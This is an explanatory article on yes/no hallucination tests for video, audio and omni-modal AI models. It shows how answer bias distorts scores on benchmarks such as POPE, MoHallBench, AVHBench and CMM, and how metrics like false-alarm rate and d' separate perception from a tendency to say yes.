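# Yes/no questions and answer bias in tests of video and audio hallucination

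## What a yes/no hallucination test is and what a biased answer does to it

A yes/no hallucination test measures how often an AI model reports things that are not in the video or sound it received. Testers give the model a clip and a short question, such as "Did you hear a dog bark?". Each question, called a probe, names one object, sound, action or event and asks whether the clip contains it. The testers know the right answers in advance, so they can mark thousands of replies by machine. But a reply depends both on what the model picked up from the clip and on how readily it says yes, and a plain score does not separate the two.

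The models are large language models with added parts for pictures and sound. Some take silent video, some take only audio, and omni-modal models take video, sound and text together. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni is a current example. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes one encoder that turns about every 160 milliseconds of sound into a unit the language model can process, and another that turns frames sampled from the video into such units. Timestamps in seconds keep the pictures and sound aligned. The model accepts more than ten hours of audio, or about 400 seconds of video at one frame per second, and generates its answer piece by piece.

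A language model has also learned which things usually go together, so it can fluently describe a sound that was never there. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni, an older model of the same family, described the sound of a helicopter as "clear and distinct" when only the picture suggested one.

A model hallucinates when it states something that the clip does not support. *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to images, video and audio, and counts a whole output as hallucinated if it contains one unsupported claim. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models, uses a narrower definition, under which the output must contradict what the video shows. The wider definition works better for yes/no questions. If a clip contains no bark, the right answer to "Did you hear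 a dog bark?" is no, even if nothing in the clip rules out a dog nearby.

### From descriptions to questions

The direct way to look for hallucinations is to ask for a description and count the false things in it. For still images, researchers have often used a score called CHAIR, the share of the objects named in a caption that are not in the picture. This score can change for reasons that have little to do with how well a model recognizes what is in the picture. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked the same models first for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The CHAIR score of LLaVA, an early open model, rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and its captions grew from 64 words to 91. LLaVA did slightly better than MultiModal-GPT on the first wording and slightly worse on the second.

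Stopping early is enough to improve a model's CHAIR score. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) made a later version, LLaVA-1.5-7B, finish sooner by raising the score of its end-of-text signal, with no retraining. CHAIR fell from 14.4% to 7.7%, but the model's perception had not improved. The share of objects in the pictures that it named also fell, from 80.5% to 67.9%.

Descriptions also have to be graded. CHAIR uses hand-written rules to match words in the caption to a list of objects, and Li and colleagues warn that such rules can misclassify the looser prose of newer models. The alternative is to have another language model grade the text. *VideoHallucer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early hallucination test for video, does not use this method because the grading model can hallucinate too.

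A yes/no question avoids most of this because the reply is one word and the tester already has the right answer. Yes/no questions are now the usual format for video. Of the 19 benchmarks that Huang and colleagues tabulate, 14 use them for at least part of the test.

Even one-word replies need a rule for deciding whether they count as yes or no. *HALLUSIONBENCH* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to grade the answers to its yes/no questions three times, because GPT-4's grades varied between runs. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) compared two rules for determining yes or no from the internal scores that LLaVA-1.5-7B gives to possible next words. One rule used only two spellings that the model never produced in 9,000 questions. On the hardest 3,000 questions, that rule counted 76% of the replies as yes. The other rule, which included the spellings the model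 did use, counted 45% of the same replies as yes.

It is less settled whether yes/no questions and free descriptions measure the same thing. Li and colleagues checked two models with fairly balanced answers. InstructBLIP answered no about 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 answered no about 1,445, of which 5 appeared. The two formats agreed closely, but the check covered only two models and simple questions about objects. *THRONE* (2024) treats invented content in free descriptions and false answers to specific questions as separate types of hallucination, and reports limited progress on the first. A good yes/no score is at most weak evidence about what a model will write when it describes a clip freely.

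### POPE, the image test that set the pattern

The template for these tests is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 for still images. They took 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a public collection whose annotators had recorded which of 80 kinds of object each picture contains. For each photograph they wrote six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The correct answer is therefore yes for half of the 3,000 questions and no for the other half.

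The present objects come straight from the annotations. For the absent ones the testers need a rule, and POPE has three, each giving its own version of the test:

- **Random:** any objects that the picture lacks.
- **Popular:** the objects most frequent in the whole collection that this picture happens to lack.
- **Adversarial:** absent objects that most often appear alongside the ones in this picture. A kitchen without a refrigerator gets a question about a refrigerator.

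Li and colleagues based the two harder rules on the objects that models had invented in captions. About half of these were among the ten most common objects in the collection. In captions for pictures of dining tables, more than half were among the ten objects that most often appear with a dining table. All three versions use the same photographs and the same 1,500 questions about present objects, so if a model scores lower on one version than on another, the difference comes from the questions about absent objects.

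### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and yes rate

A hypothetical test has 100 probes, 50 with true claims about the clips and 50 with false ones. The table shows the results for one model before and after a change, and for two models that ignore the clips.

| Model | Yes to 50 true claims | Yes to 50 false claims | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Yes rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 48 | 30 | 96% | 60% | 78% | 68% |
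| After | 39 | 12 | 78% | 24% | 51% | 77% |
| Always yes | 50 | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Always no | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The hit rate is the share of questions with the correct answer yes to which the model says yes. The false-alarm rate is the share of questions with the correct answer no to which the model says yes. The yes rate is the share of all questions to which the model says yes. On a balanced test, accuracy follows from the first two:

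accuracy = (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2

When half the claims are true and half are false, a model that always says yes scores 50% overall, the same as random guessing, but 100% on the true half. A model that always says no also scores 50% overall, but 100% on the false half. Results from one half alone can therefore mislead. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026), a study of omni-modal models, keeps only questions whose correct answer is no and counts each yes as a hallucination. This suits its purpose of detecting hallucinations from a model's internal state, but if the same questions were used to rank models, one that always says no would come out on top. The overall score also depends on the balance of true and false claims. If 80 of 100 claims were true, a model that always says yes would score 80%.

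Yes-bias is a tendency to answer yes more often than the evidence in the clip warrants, and no-bias is the same tendency towards no. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between the yes rate and the share of questions whose correct answer is yes as its most direct measure of yes-bias. The "before" model in the table has a strong yes-bias by this measure, since it answers yes to 78% of the questions and yes is correct for only 50%. The "after" model has almost none, and its accuracy is nine points higher. But d', which measures how well a model tells true claims from false ones, is about 1.5 in both rows. Accuracy rose because the model said yes less readily, which lost it nine hits but removed eighteen false alarms.

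In POPE's first results, MultiModal-GPT answered yes to every question in the popular and adversarial versions, which gave it a hit rate of 100% and an accuracy of 50%. LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl answered yes at least 95% of the time. POPE's main score, F1, hides some of this bias because it combines the hit rate with the share of yes answers that are right. On a balanced test, a model that always answers yes scores 66.7%, while one that always answers no scores zero. This also weakens one argument for the yes/no format, which is that LLaVA's F1 barely changed with the wording of the question. Li and colleagues showed that it stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four wordings, but those scores are at or just above what always answering yes would give, so the steadiness may be due more to LLaVA's habit of answering yes than to the test.

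The effect of the harder questions is easier to see in less extreme models. InstructBLIP, the best of the five that Li and colleagues tested, kept a hit rate of 93% to 94% in all three versions, but its false-alarm rate rose from 16% with random absent objects to 31% with popular ones and 45% with adversarial ones. These false-alarm rates are calculated from the published yes rates.

A model's bias can also change from one set of questions to another. In Lee's experiments, LLaVA-1.5-7B said yes to only 41% to 44% of POPE's questions, a mild bias toward no. Chan and colleagues found that the same model said yes more than 90% of the time on three other image tests in which roughly half the claims were true. Audio models show bias too. *HalluAudio* (2026) reports that Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio say yes too often about both speech and environmental sounds, while Phi-4-Multimodal is more balanced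 and more cautious.

Researchers still use POPE as a standard test, but some of its labels are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked the labels for its 500 photographs and found that 9.3% of the questions marked yes should have been marked no, while 1.7% of those marked no should have been marked yes. This imbalance favours models that readily answer yes. After they corrected the labels and dropped the ambiguous cases, InternVL2.5-26B, which had answered yes to 54% of the original questions, fell from first to tenth of 17 models on average F1. InternVL2.5-78B, which had answered yes to 44%, rose from twelfth to second. Many models also get more than 90% right on each half of the test, which makes them hard to tell apart.

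### What preference tuning adds

Preference tuning trains a model to favour one response, or one pairing of response and clip, over another. Developers use it to reduce hallucination, for example by giving the model pairs in which the less favoured response contains something false.

A model could learn from such pairs to rely more on the clip. It could also learn that claiming less is safer. Lee tested for the second possibility on POPE, using four public preference-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each comparison, Lee added a constant to the untuned model's score for yes over no, chosen so that it said yes as often as the tuned version did. The untuned model then came within 0.79 percentage points of the tuned one's accuracy in every comparison and gave the same answer to 94% to 99% of the questions. Most of tuning's effect on these answers was a change in how often the model said yes.

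In Lee's case the shift mostly lowered accuracy, because the untuned model already answered yes too rarely. With the version called RLAIF-V, the yes rate on the random questions fell from 41% to 34%, and accuracy fell from 88.4% to 82.8%. A model that starts with a bias toward yes would gain from the same shift, as the "before" model in the invented table does.

Even so, other things may change along with a model's yes rate. When Lee compared free descriptions with the same coverage of real objects, RLAIF-V's CHAIR score was still 4 to 5 points lower than the untuned model's. The yes/no scores did not reflect this improvement, and they can also rise when there is none. A higher score on a yes/no test of video or sound therefore does not by itself show whether a preference-tuned model perceives the clip better or has only become readier to say no.

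## Yes/no questions about objects, events and motion in video

A model can often answer "Is there a dog?" from a single frame. "Did the man drink from the cup?" requires more than one frame because drinking happens over time. The answer is yes only if the man is the one drinking, he lifts the cup before he puts it back, and he actually drinks. A claim about an event can be false even when every person and object it names is visible, because the actor, order or outcome may be wrong.

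Huang and colleagues add duration, number of repetitions and the identity of people across scenes to the things a video model can get wrong. They also separate distorted events from invented ones. A model that reports "standing up" has distorted an event if the person sat down, and invented one if the person never moved. A yes/no question about standing up can't distinguish these errors, because the model wrongly answers yes in both cases.

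If the question is whether a man drinks in a clip, a single sip makes yes the right answer, and no is right only if he never drinks. Models usually receive a sample of the frames, so a short sip can fall between two of them. In one experiment, a model given more frames answered yes to more false claims, although more frames should make it easier to rule an event out. *MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of frames that Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, received before it answered questions about what people do with objects. With 2 frames, it answered yes to 29.0% of the true claims and 26.5% of the false ones, so it could barely tell them apart. With 8 frames the figures were 61.9% and 40.1%, and with 128 frames they were 66.7% and 49.4%. Between 8 and 128 frames, the share of yes answers rose by about twice as many points for false claims as for true ones.

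Models also have more trouble with events than with objects in the same footage. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) asked people and two video models about both in *EventHallusion*. The models matched people on objects but fell far behind them on events, where people got almost everything right.

### Asking about the event a viewer would expect

A question about a randomly chosen false event is usually too easy. For example, a viewer can rule out a pole vault in a cooking video without watching closely. Testers therefore look for false events that fit the scene.

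EventHallusion has 400 mostly short videos and 711 questions. For part of it, Zhang and colleagues searched video platforms for events that are possible but rare, and kept a video only if all three annotators agreed that its event was uncommon. In one video, people stand in the traffic lane while a car is on the pedestrian crossing. The question describes the usual arrangement, with the car in its lane waiting for people to cross, and the right answer is no. Other videos combine ordinary and rare events, such as a woman paddling on a board and then falling into the water. Questions about these videos ask either whether the ordinary event filled the entire video or whether anything unexpected happened.

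The remaining videos show everyday events, and the false claim is only in the question. The question mentions the objects in the video but names a different common action. Zhang and colleagues blurred any captions printed on the videos so that models could not read the answer.

The eight open models in the study, all from 2023 and 2024, got between 7% and 83% of these misleading questions right. GPT-4o got all of them right. The right answer is always no, both for the misleading questions and for the videos that show a rare event throughout, so a model that always said no would score 100% on both. GPT-4o was probably not doing this, since it also got 93% on the mixed videos, where the right answer to the question about unexpected events is yes. ShareGPT4Video scored 7% on the misleading questions and 11% on the rare events, but 68% on the mixed videos, so it may have a strong tendency to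 say yes.

When Zhang and colleagues asked 11 models for free descriptions, 9 did worse on mixed videos than on videos with only rare events. On yes/no questions, all 11 did better on the mixed videos, perhaps because yes was sometimes the right answer for those videos. The paper's conclusion that most models do worse on mixed videos therefore fits the free descriptions but not the yes/no results.

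### Choosing false actions by how often they occur

MoHallBench replaces human judgement of what is common with counts. It has 11,306 clips, which last about eight seconds on average, and 40,493 questions, all about human actions. Many of the clips come from Charades, a public collection of videos of people doing everyday things at home, with labels for the actions in each. From these labels Chen and colleagues calculated how often each action occurs with each object:

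P(v | o) = N(o, v) / N(o)

Here N(o, v) is the number of times action v occurs with object o, and N(o) is the number of times any action occurs with that object. Drinking accounts for 145 of the roughly 571 recorded actions with a cup, glass or bottle, so its conditional probability is about 25%.

A high conditional probability can simply mean that an action is common everywhere. People hold and pick up almost anything. Chen and colleagues therefore also use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the action's frequency with this object to its frequency overall:

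PMI(o, v) = log [P(v | o) / P(v)]

Drinking makes up only about 0.3% of all recorded actions with objects, so it is about 84 times as frequent with a cup as it is overall. The natural logarithm of 84 gives a PMI of 4.4. Opening a refrigerator has a higher conditional probability, 56%, but a PMI of only 2.2, because people open many other things too. A PMI above zero means that the action is more likely with that object than it is overall.

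For a false question, Chen and colleagues pick an action that is absent from the clip but has a high conditional probability and a positive PMI. If someone washes a cup but never drinks from it, they could ask whether the video shows drinking from a cup. They draw the true questions from the less frequent half of each object's actions. A model that ignored the movement and guessed from the object would therefore tend to answer yes to the false questions and no to the true ones.

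The same formulas work for scenes, with the kitchen replacing the cup and cooking replacing drinking. For sequences of actions, Chen and colleagues use the probability that one action comes just before or after another. Closing a book followed opening it in 14 of 15 recorded cases, so they can cut a clip before the book closes and ask whether someone closed it.

One of their results complicates this use of PMI. Among actions with a high conditional probability for the object, Qwen3-VL wrongly accepted 26.5% in the highest PMI band, 65% in the middle band and 59% in the lowest. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model accepts a distinctive action such as drinking only with clear visual support, while picking something up seems plausible almost anywhere. Missing labels may also contribute, because an annotator can easily leave out a brief pick-up, making yes the right answer to a question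 marked no. Neuhaus and Hein found this kind of error for some objects in POPE.

### Cutting the clip before the outcome

Some actions almost always end the same way. Chen and colleagues chose 11 sports of this kind, including the long jump, which ends with a landing in the sand, and the javelin throw, which ends with the release.

In a dive, for example, the diver takes off, turns in the air and enters the water. The source videos come with labels for when each step begins, and Chen and colleagues use them to remove every frame from the start of the entry onward. They then ask, for both the full clip and the cut one, whether the video shows the diver entering the water. The right answer is yes for the full clip and no for the cut one, even though anyone who sees the diver in the air would expect the entry to follow.

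The question is fair because it is about what the video shows, and a viewer who answers yes for the cut clip is reporting what they expect to happen. But it is unusually hard for a question whose correct answer is no, because everything in the clip suggests that the missing event happens.

### Opposite, unfinished and similar actions

A video can also show the objects named in a question but a different movement. In a first experiment in *MHBench*, Kong, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 100 videos of single actions and made two altered versions of each, one reversed and one frozen on a single frame. If the original shows someone opening a book, the reversed version shows the book closing and the frozen one shows no action. They asked 11 models the same question about all three versions, such as whether the video shows the process of opening a book. No model answered correctly for all three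 versions of any video.

In their criticism of *HALLUSIONBENCH*, Zhang and colleagues point out that not every event makes sense backwards, and that reversed footage can look unlike any natural video. To avoid this problem, Kong and colleagues collected real examples of both directions for the full MHBench. Its 1,200 videos cover 20 actions, such as rolling up a sheet of paper. Each action has videos of the complete action, its opposite (unrolling the paper) and an incomplete version, in which the paper lies on the table or a hand only touches it.

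Chen and colleagues also use similarity of meaning and similarity of appearance. For meaning, they had a language model sort 500 actions into a tree of ever narrower groups, then took false actions from the same narrowest group as the true one. For example, cardiopulmonary resuscitation and the Heimlich manoeuvre are both emergency treatments but look quite different. For appearance, they took two clips from the same longer video that show the same people and background, but only one clip contains the action. They checked these pairs by hand.

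### Putting several claims into one question

A question can also combine claims, as in "Does the man in the red shirt pick up the cup before the camera moves left?" *Learning to Decode Against Compositional Hallucination in Video Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Zha and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniVCHall to compare such questions with questions that make a single claim. OmniVCHall has 823 videos, about half of them AI-generated, and 9,027 questions, some of them multiple-choice. The claims concern objects, scenes, events, actions, relations, attributes, timing and camera movement. Questions about camera movement can show whether a model mistakes a zoom for an object coming closer.

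Xing and colleagues tested 39 models and found that combined questions generally lowered accuracy. On real-world videos, the strongest models lost accuracy because they accepted fewer true claims, not because they accepted more false ones. GPT-5.2 accepted 69% of the true single claims but only 57% of the true combined ones, while its false-alarm rate (the share of false claims it accepted) fell from 23% to 19%. Gemini 3 Pro's acceptance of true claims fell from 68% to 53%, and its false-alarm rate stayed at 16%. On AI-generated videos, both models' false-alarm rates also rose by five or six percentage points.

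Some of the lost hits may occur because a combined claim is true only if all of its parts are true, so a model that doubts any one part will tend to answer no. A model that accepts each true part 85% of the time, independently of the others, will accept three together only 61% of the time. A false combination may contain several errors, and the model needs to notice only one to reject it. Some weaker models behaved differently. The smallest version of VideoChat-Flash accepted 89% of true claims in both formats on real-world videos, and its false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 68%.

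### How ten models answered MoHallBench

Chen and colleagues tested ten open models with seven or eight billion parameters each. The table gives their answers to the plain question "Does the video show …?" for three kinds of false claim. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Typical for the scene: hit rate | False-alarm rate | Typical for the object: hit rate | False-alarm rate | Outcome cut from the clip: hit rate | False-alarm rate |
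|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 95% | 47% | 85% | 66% | 100% | 99% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 82% | 28% | 71% | 51% | 100% | 86% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 99% | 71% | 98% | 90% | 100% | 99% |
| Molmo-2-8B | 85% | 16% | 72% | 30% | 96% | 74% |
| Perception-LM-8B | 85% | 16% | 79% | 40% | 99% | 80% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% | 88% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62% | 14% | 50% | 24% | 93% | 72% |
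| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87% | 33% | 66% | 46% | 100% | 96% |
| Tarsier2-7B | 84% | 17% | 71% | 42% | 98% | 52% |
| VideoLlama3-7B | 94% | 50% | 93% | 75% | 100% | 87% |
| Average | 87% | 38% | 78% | 56% | 98% | 85% |

The models recognized most of the actions that occurred but were much worse at rejecting actions that did not. Chen and colleagues' main scores, which average this wording with a reversed one, show the same gap. On actions typical for an object, InternVL3 averaged 83.6% on clips that contained the action and 38.7% on clips without it.

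Models made the most errors on questions about missing outcomes. Even Tarsier2, the best model on these questions, answered yes for about half of the outcomes that Chen and colleagues had cut from the videos. The average false-alarm rate on the other kinds of false question was 62% for an expected earlier or later action, 54% for actions with a similar meaning and 57% for clips that look alike.

Models also supplied the missing endings when nobody asked about them, so a habit of saying yes cannot be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues had each model describe the cut clips in its own words, and counted the descriptions that mentioned or implied the missing outcome. Nine of the ten models mentioned or implied it in 36% to 67% of their descriptions, while Tarsier2 did so in only 6%. One description of a dive ended with the diver "entering the water with minimal splash", which the clip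 did not show.

These rates are lower than the false-alarm rates for the same kind of clip. LLaVA-Video, for example, mentioned or implied the missing outcome in 36% of its descriptions but answered yes to 86% of the questions about it. The question itself may suggest the ending, or the model's description may omit something the model would confirm if asked.

### Why harder false questions raise false alarms

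A model can give more false alarms on one set of questions than on another even if its threshold for answering yes stays the same. Suppose a hypothetical model scores each claim from 0 to 100 for how well the clip seems to support it, and answers yes whenever the score is above 60. Scores for true claims are normally distributed with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, so 84% of them pass. False claims about unlikely events average 40 with the same spread, so only 2% pass. If the testers replace these with false claims about expected events, which average 60 because the clip contains much of what normally accompanies such events, half of them pass.

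The cut-off stays at 60, but accuracy on a balanced test falls from 91% to 67%, and the yes rate rises from 43% to 67%. By Chan and colleagues' measure of yes-bias, the model would seem to have gone from a slight no-bias to a clear yes-bias. InstructBLIP showed the same pattern on the harder versions of POPE.

Chen and colleagues' experiments with diving videos come close to a direct demonstration. They cut the videos at different points and asked Qwen3-VL each time whether the diver entered the water, and the right answer was always no.

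| Point at which the clip ends, as a share of the full dive | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 19% | 55% | 86% | 97% | 99.9% | 100% |

The model and the question were the same in every column, so a fixed tendency to say yes cannot explain the rise. The columns differed in how strongly the clip suggested a completed dive. Wrong yes answers also depended on how similar the false action was to the true one. Qwen3-VL accepted 55% of false actions from the narrowest group that contained the true one, but 2% of those from a neighbouring group and 1% of those from further away. A model with a general tendency to say yes would have accepted many more of the distant actions.

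Bias can still be part of the problem, and comparing models on the same questions can reveal it. On MHBench, VideoLaVIT correctly answered 99.6% of the questions whose answer was yes and none of those whose answer was no. PLLaVA got 14% and 81% right, respectively. The videos and questions were the same for both, so the difficulty of the questions cannot explain why VideoLaVIT so strongly favoured yes and PLLaVA no. A model that scores poorly on false claims may still have learned something about motion. VideoChat2-Mistral rejected only 20% of false claims, but when Kong and colleagues let it choose between the action, its opposite and neither, it did better than any other model, though still far from perfectly.

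A model's apparent bias can also reverse between sets of questions. Qwen2.5-VL answered yes to 37% of MoHallBench's questions about actions typical for an object, which looks like a no-bias, but to 82% of those about outcomes, which looks like a yes-bias. Questions about false claims can also hide differences between models if they are hard enough. InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL both answered yes to at least 99% of the questions about missing outcomes, so they seem equally biased on those questions alone. But when the false claims were about actions typical for a scene, InternVL3 answered no to 53% and Qwen2-VL to only 12%. Qwen2-VL answered yes to at least 88% of the false claims of every kind in this wording, which is much better evidence of a yes-bias than its score on the hardest questions.

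## Yes/no questions about sounds and about sound and picture together

POPE's design carries over to sound almost unchanged. "Is there a chair in the image?" becomes "Is there a sound of a dog in the audio?", and the testers need recordings whose sounds are listed. Kuan, Huang and Lee (2024), in *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions*, used AudioCaps, a public collection of everyday recordings with sound labels and human-written captions. They took 15,110 true claims from the labels and added 15,110 false ones under each of POPE's three rules for choosing absent things. They asked the questions in five wordings, such as "Can you hear the sound of [object]?".

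They tested four audio models and, for comparison, a two-step system. First, a captioning model describes the clip and a speech recognizer transcribes any speech. ChatGPT then answers the question from these texts alone. The rates in the table are calculated from the published accuracy and recall. The hit rates are nearly the same in both versions because both use the same true claims.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate, random | Accuracy, random | False-alarm rate, adversarial | Accuracy, adversarial |
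|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 99% | 70% | 65% | 88% | 56% |
| SALMONN-7B | 99% | 87% | 56% | 79% | 60% |
| SALMONN-13B | 99% | 63% | 68% | 79% | 60% |
| LTU-AS | 60% | 56% | 52% | 59% | 50% |
| Two-step system | 62% | 2% | 80% | 20% | 71% |

Three of the four audio models answered yes to almost every question where yes was correct and to most where no was correct. When Kuan and colleagues asked for descriptions of the clips instead, the same three did about as well as a specialized captioning model. About 28% of the things Qwen-Audio-Chat named were not in the clip, against 27% for the captioning model, and each named about 15% of the things that were in the clip. The fourth model, LTU-AS, did badly on both tasks. Kuan and colleagues conclude that the models process the audio well enough but have trouble interpreting the questions.

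The captions alone do not establish this. A description that covers 15% of the listed things leaves out most of the sounds that the questions ask about, so the model may not have heard those. The two-step system is better evidence, because ChatGPT had only captions of roughly the same quality and still beat Qwen-Audio-Chat by 15 points on the random questions. Most of that gap comes from how readily the two say yes. On the random questions, d' is about 2 for Qwen-Audio-Chat and 2.3 for the two-step system, and on the adversarial ones it is a little over 1 for both. These are rough estimates, since d' is unstable when a hit rate is close to 100%, but they suggest that Qwen-Audio-Chat could have scored nearly as well if it had needed more evidence before saying yes.

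Models also make errors because they have trouble telling sounds apart. Even an unbiased model with a d' of 1 is only 69% accurate. LTU-AS had little bias, but it accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rate.

Rewording the request also changed the models' answers about the same sounds. Adding "Focus on the given audio and answer the following question" raised SALMONN-7B's F1 on the random questions by 32 points and lowered LTU-AS's by 12. Kuan and colleagues calculate F1 with "no" as the answer to be detected, whereas POPE uses "yes", so in their test a model that always says no scores 66.7% and one that always says yes scores zero. A large rise in this F1 can therefore simply mean that the model has started to say no.

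A follow-up experiment has the same problem. In *Can Large Audio-Language Models Truly Hear?*, Kuan and Lee (2024) mixed short sounds such as coughs into background recordings, made versions with and without one particular sound, and asked about that sound in both. Most open models said yes far too often, and Qwen2-Audio did so for 92% of the questions. When the models had to describe each clip before answering, SALMONN-13B's accuracy rose from 59.5% to 65.1%. But its hit rate fell from 96% to 47% as its false-alarm rate fell from 77% to 17%, so it was no better at telling the clips apart (d' was about 1 before and 0.9 after). Its accuracy rose because it switched from saying yes too often to saying no too often, which happened to produce slightly fewer errors.

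### Subtracting the answer a model gives to silence

If a model says yes to "Is there a sound of a dog?" when the recording is silent, that yes cannot come from the sound. Hsu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding*, use this to correct the model's answers without retraining it. They run each question twice, once with the real clip and once with a silent clip of the same length, and combine the scores that the model gives to each possible next word:

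new score = (1 + α) × score with the clip − α × score with silence

The number α sets the strength of the correction. The answer to a yes/no question depends on the lead, which is the score for yes minus the score for no. Suppose the clip contains no dog, but yes leads by 3 in silence and by 1 with the clip. The answer would normally be yes, but with α = 1 the new lead is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so the answer becomes no. If the clip does contain a dog and the lead with it is 5, the new lead is 7 and the answer stays yes.

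If silence produced the same lead c for every question, the method would only move the threshold for saying yes, so that the model said yes whenever its lead with the clip exceeded αc / (1 + α). Its ability to tell true claims from false ones would not change. The method can do more because the lead in silence varies between questions, and may, for instance, be larger for common sounds than for rare ones.

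Hsu and colleagues tried several strengths with Qwen2-Audio on the random version of Kuan and colleagues' questions. Every run in the table, including the one with α = 0, began with the request to focus on the audio. The hit rates, false-alarm rates and d' follow from the published accuracies and yes rates.

| α | Yes rate | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.6% | 59.4% | 92% | 73% | 0.8 |
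| 0.5 | 71.0% | 70.5% | 92% | 51% | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 59.6% | 76.2% | 86% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 49.4% | 76.7% | 76% | 23% | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 39.0% | 73.8% | 63% | 15% | 1.4 |

The first step looks like a real improvement, because false alarms fell by more than 20 points with almost no loss of hits. After that, d' hardly changes. Accuracy still rises by six points between α = 0.5 and α = 1.5, but nearly all of that gain comes from the model answering yes less often. At α = 2 it answers yes too rarely, and accuracy drops.

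The method did not raise accuracy on the adversarial questions. Qwen2-Audio fell from 48.7% with no correction or added request to 46.0% at α = 1, and SALMONN-7B fell from 50.9% to 48.2%. But F1 rose from 24.7% to 43.5% for Qwen2-Audio and from 17.7% to 45.6% for SALMONN-7B. Hsu and colleagues prefer F1 here because it gives more weight to rejecting absent sounds, but always answering no would beat both corrected models, with 50% accuracy and an F1 of 66.7%. The evidence for the method comes from the random questions and from Clotho-AQA, a set of general questions about recordings, where Qwen2-Audio's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 81.4% at α = 0.5.

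### Asking about one sense while the other misleads

When a model receives sound and picture together, either can suggest something false about the other. A television screen may be in view but silent, or a bell may ring out of view. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *AVHBench*, built two sets of questions around such cases:

- "Is [object] making sound in the audio?" has 2,290 questions. In the true claims the object is visible and makes a sound. In the false ones it is visible but silent.
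- "Is [object] visible in the video?" has 1,136 questions. In the true claims the object is again both visible and audible. In the false ones it makes a sound but never appears.

Half of the claims in each set are true. To find suitable objects, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 existing captions and automatic picture tags for each video, and had it sort the objects by whether they could be seen, heard or both. Human annotators corrected the results. Many ordinary videos contain no conflict between sound and picture, so nearly half of the test's 2,136 videos have a soundtrack from another video.

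The six models tested did badly, and several had an extreme bias. Video-LLaMA answered yes to almost every question and so scored 50% on both sets. PandaGPT was the most accurate, with 61.3% on sounds and 58.5% on sights, but it accepted 64% of the false claims about sounds and 74% of those about sights. Two models scored far below 50% on sounds, possibly because some of their replies contained no clear yes or no.

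Kim and colleagues then repeated the questions with only the relevant input, so models answered questions about sights without the soundtrack. PandaGPT's false-alarm rate on sights fell from 74% to 59%, while its hit rate fell only from 91% to 89%. OneLLM, which had not been trained on sound and picture together, improved much more. Its hit rate rose from 65% to 79%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 57% to 26%. A change in bias would have moved both rates in the same direction, so the soundtrack must have made it harder for OneLLM to tell true claims from false ones.

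### CMM and its two scores

Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, introduced a broader test, CMM. It has 1,200 clips in six groups of 200, and each clip comes with one true and one false claim, phrased as "Did you see … in the video?" or "Did you hear … in the audio?". In three of the groups, one source of information should tempt the model to ignore another:

- Visual dominance: a hammer is in view but the soundtrack has only speech and birdsong, and the false question is about hammering.
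- Audio dominance: thunder is audible but no lightning appears, and the false question is about lightning.
- Language dominance: a video shows something that contradicts common sense, such as shoes worn on fingers, and the false question describes the usual arrangement.

The questions in the other three groups are based on things that often occur together in training data. In the visual-language group, the false question might be about a phone because a person is in view. In the audio-language group, which has only sound, the false question is about barking when a dog is whimpering. In the visual-audio-language group, birdsong may suggest a tree that is not in the picture, or a tree may suggest birdsong that is not in the audio.

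CMM has two scores. Perception accuracy is the share of true claims that a model accepts, which is the hit rate. Hallucination resistance is the share of false claims that it rejects, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. Other papers have adopted these scores, including *OmniDPO* (2025), which presents a preference-tuning method for omni-modal models.

The name "perception accuracy" is misleading because the score rises with yes-bias, just as "hallucination resistance" rises with no-bias. Each group has equal numbers of true and false claims, so the average of the two scores is the ordinary accuracy, and the yes rate can also be calculated from them. The table gives the accuracy and yes rate for six of the ten models that Leng and colleagues tested on the audio-language group.

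| Model | Perception accuracy | Hallucination resistance | Average | Yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingGPT | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 98.5% | 34.5% | 66.5% | 82% |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 94% | 14.5% | 54% | 90% |
| SALMONN | 93% | 59% | 76% | 67% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 77.5% | 94% | 86% | 42% |
| Reka-core | 25% | 76% | 50.5% | 24.5% |

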